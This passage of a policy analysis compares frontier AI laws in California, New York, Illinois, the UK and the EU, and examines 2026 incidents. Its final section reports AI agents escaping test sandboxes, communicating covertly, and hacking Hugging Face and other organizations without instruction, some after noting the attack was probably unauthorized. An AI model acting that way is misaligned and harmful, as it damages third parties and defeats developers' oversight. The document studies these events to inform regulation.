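2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

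These definitions leave out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model and nobody got hurt, the company would not have to tell Cal OES, though the European Code would give it five days to tell the AI Office. If a criminal gang directed a model to attack a hospital and ten patients died, the attack would probably not be reportable in California either, because the gang controlled the model throughout, nobody stole any weights, and ten deaths are too few to meet the definition of a catastrophe.

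The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require anyone to be harmed. It is also the part of SB 53 that deals most directly with model behavior, and its conditions are strict.

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require a root cause analysis, and updates are optional.

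Members of the public can report incidents too, although Cal OES only has to review developers' reports. It can pass reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, it must publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies.

### False statements and whistleblowers

Because companies write almost everything the public will read, the law forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

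The whistleblower chapter gives the state a second source of information. It protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not to journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

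Large developers must also run an internal channel through which employees can make reports anonymously. They must update the employee who made a report every month on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter, except for any officer or director the employee has accused.

In court, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues and can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

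### What the law leaves to the company

SB 53 doesn't require models to reach a set level of safety. No state body tests the models, companies don't have to hire auditors, and the law gives no official the power to delay a release or withdraw a model. A developer could report that its new model would probably help an amateur make a pathogen and release it the same day, and SB 53 would not prevent the release unless the company's own framework prohibited it.

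Earlier versions went further. The Assembly committee listed the concessions that lawmakers made to meet objections from opponents, and the main ones, apart from penalties, were these:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for Cal OES |
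| Some kinds of incident | Reportable without actual harm | Reportable only after harm |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |
| Changes to the law's scope | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, *SB 53*, explains the date in the first row. Few firms knew how to audit an AI developer, and lawmakers wanted to give the "nascent industry" time to grow.

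Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it after these cuts, although the committee noted that some organizations might not have had time to update their positions.

### How a published promise constrains a company

A company might promise in its framework not to release a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent until two outside teams have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. Before SB 53, no law prohibited the company from dropping the second team during a busy launch. Now doing so would violate SB 53, and the attorney general could sue. A safety team member who noticed the violation could report it with legal protection. The company would commit a further violation if it claimed in its transparency report that both teams had done their work.

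The company could rewrite the promise, but it would have to publish the new version and give a reason. Customers, competitors and the press could then ask why the old safeguard was no longer needed.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law. Investors and the public can compare one company's framework with another's, look for gaps between a company's framework and its release report, and complain to the attorney general. Critics of OpenAI have already filed such a complaint about its GPT-5.3-Codex model.

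A court applying SB 53 would mostly ask whether the company did what it had promised. Brookings argues that the law's catastrophic risk standard creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate", which overstates it a little, because courts normally judge a duty of care by what a reasonable company would have done.

Brookings is more convincing on competition. Much of the law requires large companies to do what they already claimed to do. A developer that spends three weeks on the tests it promised therefore has less reason to worry that a rival will quietly skip its own and release first. But the law only protects the developer against rivals that promised something similar.

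### The case for gathering evidence first

The people who designed this approach defend it mainly as a way to learn. Bommasani and colleagues, who introduced "trust but verify" in the California report, wanted policy to draw on broad evidence and reduce material risks while still considering the benefits of innovation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to implement SB 53, develops the argument by describing an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

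SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma. The companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

Legislating too early is a real risk. If California had passed a law in 2025 requiring fifty one-hour hacking exercises before each release, the test would have lost most of its value once customers began running models as agents for days. Developers would still have had to run it, and some would have cited their passing scores as proof of safety. Correcting the law would also have taken time, because California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), and a faster route generally needs a two-thirds vote or emergency action.

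When each company writes its own framework, regulators can also compare several methods before choosing one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, similarly argues that regulation should start with mandatory disclosure because AI is developing too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

The Carnegie study partly defends its writers' own work. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, had helped write the California report, and by the time the study appeared, one contributor had joined Cal OES and another had joined Anthropic. The study nevertheless concludes that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California needs stronger outside evaluation and better information about serious incidents.

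The evidence dilemma is a good argument against writing detailed safety tests into a statute, but a much weaker one against checking whether a company ran the tests it promised. An auditor would hold the company only to its own methods, which the company could change whenever it found better ones.

### Weak plans, few checks and narrow protection

A company can write a framework that promises very little, and SB 53 gives it a reason to, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Promising to "delay release if the model solves more than thirty of our fifty exercises" could lead to a lawsuit, but promising to "consider appropriate measures in light of all relevant factors" almost never could.

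Defenders of SB 53 can reply that even a vague framework is public, so people can compare it with those of more careful competitors. The European Code of Practice also limits how vague some developers can be, because it requires measurable risk tiers from companies that follow it. But these pressures do little to constrain a developer that neither follows the Code nor cares about its reputation for safety, and a law is most needed for developers of that kind.

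The second complaint is that nobody checks what developers report. Moses points out that developers write most of the disclosures themselves, and argues that their internal risk reports have consistently underestimated threats and left out important information. The statute provides few tools for checking these reports, although the Carnegie study says the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". Cal OES can receive and review reports, but SB 53 doesn't give it access to a company's models, raw test results or offices. The attorney general can sue but first needs a reason to suspect a violation, which a company's own report is unlikely to provide.

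Employees can report what officials can't see, so the limits on SB 53's whistleblower protections matter. They disappointed some of the law's early supporters more than any other part of it. The San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments made in early September 2025 removed protections for contractors, board members and most ordinary staff. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads protect contractors as well as employees, and cover any safety hazard. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages and leaves its remedies unclear, which could make a case long and expensive for the employee.

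Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that wider whistleblower protection would have allowed more people to use it unfairly against companies. Gandhi said the sponsors wanted to balance protecting the public with protecting trade secrets. The trade-secret argument would be stronger if the law let employees take secrets to the press. The law protects only reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, and those reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

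SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before anyone gets hurt. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk. The Public Press therefore overstated the law's limits when it wrote that employees generally have protection only after a safety problem has caused injury or death. The law's list of incidents, most of which do require harm, matters only for deciding which employees count as covered.

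An older California law also protects staff outside the safety team who tell the authorities about a suspected violation of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for violations of its own rules. So a software engineer who sees the company skip a test it promised in its framework can report this to the attorney general.

Whistleblower protection is weakest when a company is doing something dangerous that its framework never ruled out. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports this only if the danger is catastrophic, and it doesn't protect a software engineer who isn't covered. Vague promises in a framework leave the attorney general with less to enforce and employees with fewer violations to report.

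### What New York and Illinois changed

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the whole text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to the Public Press, which cites local reporting. OpenAI and a political fund that its president helped finance had lobbied for that change.

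The bill's sponsors resisted, and the Public Press says they kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability in the law that Hochul signed in December 2025. New York also relies on its existing whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if that danger falls short of a catastrophe. But the final act is much closer to California's law than the first bill was. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, with one prominent exception.

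That exception is in Illinois, where a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, after the House passed it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk reports. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two states. The bill also shortened the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*. California allows 15 days.

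The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). That is still two years before the audits that California dropped would have started. Illinois lawmakers evidently decided either that the auditing industry would be ready sooner or that it would grow faster once companies had to hire auditors.

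Illinois kept the rest of California's design but added the audit, conceding that publication alone doesn't show whether a company has done what it promised. The auditor checks compliance with the act, so the audit mainly examines the developer's conduct. If a framework promised fifty one-hour hacking exercises, the auditor could confirm that the company ran all fifty and reported the scores honestly, but might not discover that the exercises were too short to show what the model could do.

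The Illinois audits should still matter beyond the state. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Developers sell the same models across the country, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws, taken together, a de facto national standard.

### California reconsiders

California took up outside checks again in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 creates state-approved "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Unless California, home to many of the leading AI companies, adds that requirement, the duty to use an auditor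 will come from Illinois.

A week later, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans after a series of incidents with AI agents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says that "the state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards. The recommendations also include independent testing at every stage from training to release, wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Another would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

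The new proposal's shutdown power would bring back the kill switch from SB 1047 and let the state decide when to use it. Critics had attacked the earlier kill switch as technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn them into law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan made the first attempt on 7 December 2026, when she introduced AB 1. The bill would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers, require risk assessments before both internal use and release, cut the deadline for incident reports to 24 hours and strengthen whistleblower protection.

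California started with disclosure, learned more about the risks and is now considering firmer rules, which supporters of "trust but verify" could present as the plan working. But companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about the past year's incidents. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any of those incidents, including an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI, met SB 53's threshold for a report.

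## The United Kingdom: voluntary testing by a government institute

Britain has no frontier AI law, so a developer there has no special duty to publish a safety framework, report an incident or let officials examine its models. AISI has to ask developers for early access to their models.

### From the agreement to the results

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan described the work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) as a "voluntary collaboration" with leading developers, both before and after release. No statute sets the terms for testing an unreleased model, so the company and AISI must negotiate how early AISI gets the model, in what form and for how long. Google DeepMind has also signed a memorandum with AISI on joint research, which AISI presents as a deepening of their partnership. Such memorandums usually record what both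 sides intend without giving either side legally enforceable rights.

In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI had pre-deployment access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). That list leaves out Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer, although AISI can test their models after release.

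The institute asks for more access to models than customers get. Commercial models often come with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. If testers left these on, a low score in a hacking test could mean either that the model was bad at hacking or that a classifier had stopped it from trying. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it disabled the companies' cyber classifiers and gave the models internet access to measure the most they could do. Some of the models then acted on real systems outside the test. Other AISI research examines how well the safeguards prevent misuse.

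The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it also has "privileged access" to how developers build their models, which helps it support their safety decisions. But unlike the European Commission, it can't require developers to show it any particular document.

The July tests consisted of 122 runs over four days, where a run is one attempt by a model at a task. AISI isn't guaranteed even four days with a new model, while the European Code suggests 20 business days for most risks. Software makes short tests more productive. AISI built Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, which other national institutes and independent evaluators now use, including some in the United States.

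The institute studies how much a model can help with cyberattacks, how reliably it behaves as its makers intend, and how people could keep control of one that doesn't. It also examines whether models can do AI research on their own, copy themselves or manipulate people. These topics overlap heavily with the risks that the European Code requires developers to assess.

The company can use the results to decide what to fix before release. AISI also briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. It publishes some of its findings in a periodic report on trends in frontier AI, scientific papers and blog posts. In one post, the institute estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In answering Parliament, Narayan gave the total number of models tested but didn't name them or describe their results.

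### Staff, money and computing power

The institute tested more than 30 models between November 2023 and October 2025, or a little over one a month. In mid-2026 it reported having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It also had priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers.

In December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), gave a higher figure of £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Metreweli compared this with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion a year, or £1 for the institute for every £25,000 spent on AI. The comparison makes the institute look weaker than it is, because testing a model costs far less than training one or building the data centers to run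 it. But AISI must hire from the same small pool of experts as the companies, and it pays less.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government and finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Its technical leaders have included people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know how such companies work, but an institute that hires leaders from the firms it tests has to take care to stay independent.

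The November 2026 Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement did not give AISI's share.

### The American partner

AISI's closest counterpart is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them. Joint testing lets each institute check the other's methods and spares companies from arranging separate tests with each.

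The partners aren't equals, because most of the companies are American. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before AISI regained access. On 12 October the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". So AISI now seems to need the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'.

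### Why ministers prefer consent

Ministers defend the voluntary system mainly by pointing to the access it has given AISI. Three of the leading developers let a foreign government test their most important models before release, though no law requires it. A company has good reason to be more open with AISI than with a regulator, because it gets free help from AISI's specialists, some of whom have access to government secrets. If its engineers tell a regulator that a safeguard fails one time in twenty, they may be supplying evidence for a fine, so the company's lawyers will want to review every answer.

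This argument is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows what the same companies would have shown a British regulator. The European Commission is trying to combine the two approaches by starting with informal talks and using its formal powers only if needed. If companies are just as candid with the Commission, the case for having no powers will look much weaker.

Ministers can also argue that an institute can change its tests faster than Parliament can change a law. AISI, which designed itself "like a startup in the government", has had to keep replacing its tests, because a test that the best models pass can't measure how much more they can do. Two OpenAI systems recently passed its hardest hacking test in five hours.

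AISI's figures on autonomous hacking give a sense of the speed. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Suppose that a bill takes 18 months from first draft to taking effect. If the doubling time is five months, the tasks that models can complete grow in that time by a factor of

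2^(18/5) ≈ 12

A test written into the bill would therefore be far too short by the time it became compulsory. But a law could avoid this by giving AISI the right to examine a model and letting its staff choose the tests.

The third argument, about Britain's position in the world, came from the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December 2026. He rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, and said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. The danger, he said, would be if Britain took a legal step and, "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials fear a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American systems.

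Reynolds also said that having rules and nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. Most of the best models come from companies based in the United States and China, and a British law that drove those companies away would leave AISI with fewer models to test. British firms and public services, including those that defend networks, might then have to use older models.

### What the institute can do with a bad result

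If a test reveals a problem, AISI can tell the company, tell ministers or publish the results. It can't require the company to fix the model or delay the release. A company that wants to avoid an embarrassing or dangerous launch may well listen, but one that disagrees with the result can release the model on schedule. AISI will still need that company's consent to test its next model early, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful in public. It is also constrained because it is part of the government and its most important warnings go to ministers first.

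AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave their most serious warning so far in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" as a result. They also wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and it is also quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain’s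 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The warning had a quick effect on the government. Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, announced a Cabinet committee on AI with the Prime Minister in the chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The aim is a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

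- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to OpenAI's. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

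Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but they could carry on as before. Only the Prime Minister and other ministers could turn the institute's warning into policy. Six days after Burnham called for independent checks on developers, the Business Secretary declined to make such checks compulsory.

AISI may find it easier to publish a warning about the whole field than one about a particular product, because a general warning doesn't embarrass a company whose cooperation the institute needs. The letter therefore shows that AISI can be blunt with ministers, but it is weaker evidence that the public would hear about a dangerous model whose maker wanted to release it.

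### Four gaps, and the government's replies

Critics had described this weakness for months. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group on data and AI, reported in July 2026 that AISI had world-class technical capacity but no connection to regulatory action, which left a gap between finding risks and preventing harm. It called for a dedicated regulator with the power to make companies provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

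The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in November. It had heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises AISI's work as "invaluable" but names ten gaps in the British system. Seven of the committee's 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. The government normally has two months to answer a committee report. So far, its answers come mostly from speeches, interviews and press releases, some of which predate the report.

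The second gap the committee identified is the lack of statutory powers to access models. A developer can give AISI a model two days before release, or a version with its safeguards still on, or nothing. The government replies that the leading companies already cooperate and that compulsion would be counter-productive. This is a fair description of three companies in 2026, but it applies less well to a new competitor that never agreed to take part, or to the Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. A law would also be hard to enforce against those Chinese developers, and AISI can test their models only after it is too late to recall them.

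The third gap, independent verification of safety claims, is easy to confuse with model testing. Suppose a developer says that it removed dangerous biology papers from its training data, that only 40 employees can copy the model's weights, and that two outside teams failed to break its safeguards. Testing the finished model might cast doubt on the claim about safeguards but would reveal little about how many employees can copy the weights. Someone would have to examine the company's records and systems.

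The government accepts much of this in principle. In October it said that AI verification, an emerging field that develops ways to check such claims, would be important in reducing serious risks, and it promised details of its support later. Burnham's third guardrail has a similar aim. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for private assurance firms in sensitive areas, and that Britain's national accreditation body then certify the firms that meet them. That would increase the number of qualified checkers, but developers would still decide whether to give them access. Illinois addressed this by requiring large developers to hire an auditor.

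The government has moved furthest on the sixth gap, mandatory incident reporting. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organizations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for firms that skimp on security. The bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends to data centers and firms that manage other organizations' computers. In October ministers said they would consider how the wider regime could cover serious AI incidents and near misses, including cases where an autonomous system escapes human oversight.

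As the government describes it, the bill mainly covers organizations that get attacked. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the attack within a day, while the developer of the model might have no duty to report anything. The developer would often know more about the cause, since it may hold the logs of what the agent did. If the agent nearly shut down the network, perhaps nobody would have to report it. Ministers have promised to look at this problem but have not said who would report near misses, or to whom.

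The seventh gap the committee identifies is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Narayan's answer in October was to appeal to the companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The committee thinks this decision shouldn't rest with developers. It wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, and notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

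A power to halt models would need a standard for using it, but the first gap the committee identified is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. In *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, Rough (2026) notes that people still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Without a standard, a minister might never use the power, or might use it after a single alarming news report. The European Union hasn't settled this either, and its Code lets companies set the thresholds.

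The committee proposes five approaches that would work together, since it doesn't think one new law would be enough. They are targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for the public, criminal penalties for harmful misuse, and an international convention.

### The bill that has not arrived

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim more cautiously. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and give the institute more independence from ministers. No such bill followed. When a written question in October 2025 asked the government to assess the effect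 of mandatory testing, Narayan described the voluntary system in reply and didn't mention a mandatory one.

In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Burnham became Prime Minister the same month and "scattered responsibility for technology policy across government", as Ball (2026) puts it in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. The reorganization abolished the technology department, which was AISI's parent department and the natural sponsor for a bill. Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that in September some parts of the department had still not been assigned to another part of government.

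The government was also struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Four days after that article, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". On 5 December, Metreweli called for independent testing before release to become an established part of AI development, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine. Reynolds rejected a legal duty the next day.

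In early December 2026, the government had no bill before Parliament to give AISI statutory powers. It was putting international agreement first, although Burnham had kept open the option of introducing protections before the G20 talks finish. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and an agreement there might still need a British law to carry it out.

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The European Union already does this for its own market, and most of the leading American developers have signed its Code. If Reynolds meant that a single government can't pass a frontier AI law, that was wrong. But the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a company would give up much less by leaving Britain.

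How much a company would resist depends on what the law required. A duty to give AISI the access that three leading developers already provide would add little burden for them and would mainly affect companies that had refused. A regulator with the power to block releases would be a much bigger change. Reynolds's warning is more convincing against a law creating such a regulator than against a duty to provide access. Even the voluntary system didn't prevent the interruption in September.

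Even a modest law would be difficult to draft. As eWeek points out, it would have to say whether the duty covers only the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access. If the duty covered only the base model, a developer could comply fully with a test that never gave the model the tools it needs to break into another firm's servers. But AISI would need far more than 100 technical staff if the duty covered every agent that customers can build from the model.

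## Whether the rules apply before a model is released: the agent incidents of summer 2026

Much of what the three regimes ask for is due around a model's release. The EU's Model Report and California's transparency report are due by release day, and AISI does its most important testing before release. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during an internal test. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

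### Breaches during testing

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when the company was training several research models as agents in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. Many of these agents were supposed to have no internet access or contact with one another, but they found ways to get both. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Their staff closed the gaps they had found and restarted the company's hacking tests, but the agents soon got out again.

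The test that led to the breach, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that were stuck searched other companies' systems for answers, and on 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to do this. Some agents continued after noting in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, while others refused to take part.

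Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, when agents were already attacking its own research systems. Its investigators linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

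More details came out at a security conference on 5 August and in a technical report on 26 August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, published their own investigation of the models' behavior the same day as the report.

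OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked into three outside organizations. The models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Unlike OpenAI's models, these therefore didn't have to break out. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the incidents between April and July.

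These models ran with fewer safeguards than customers get. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software that ChatGPT adds to the model, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. The breaches are therefore better evidence of what developers do with models before release, when few outsiders can see them, than of how released products behave.

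### The Hugging Face breach under each regime

| | European Union | California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it reportable? | Probably under the Code; lawyers dispute whether the Act applies | No, according to the state | No such duty exists |
| To whom? | AI Office | Cal OES | Nobody |
| Did OpenAI report it? | Yes | No report required; OpenAI told the public | No report required; OpenAI told the public |
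| What could the authority do next? | Demand information, test models, order safeguards, restrict or recall a model, impose fines | The attorney general could sue if OpenAI had broken its own framework or misled the public | AISI could ask for access, test models, advise ministers and publish |

The EU entry is marked "probably" partly because the breach doesn't fit the Act's definition of a serious incident well. Nobody died, and a site for sharing models is hard to describe as critical infrastructure. A break-in might count as "serious harm to property", but DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The breach fits much better under the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks. OpenAI had signed the Code, and on that reading it had five days to report from 20 July, when it learned that its models were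 responsible.

OpenAI notified the AI Office, but that doesn't settle whether it had to, since a company may report as a precaution. The Commission makes this easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

OpenAI didn't report every incident. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson told the news site the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company but had received no formal report.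 OpenAI also hadn't reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which seems right. That reading doesn't necessarily break the law. If the agents only fetched public files from RubyGems, there may have been nothing serious to report, and even a failed break-in would have to cause some harm to meet the Act's definition. But the Commission learned of a disputed incident from outsiders, four months after it happened, and the account that made a report unnecessary was OpenAI's own. Earlier that month, the Commission had publicly warned developers to take incident reporting seriously.

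### The dispute over unreleased models

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, a digital policy expert at the think tank CEP, argues that this probably puts the breach outside the Act's reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters reads the reporting duty in Article 55 as covering only models already on the market, and calls the gap "structural" because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

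One argument against this reading is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in the real world. MLex (2026) points out that it's unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a test that should have been contained. The agents acted on real systems, but OpenAI hadn't chosen to test them on Hugging Face, and its lawyers could argue that a laboratory test doesn't become a field trial because a model escapes from it.

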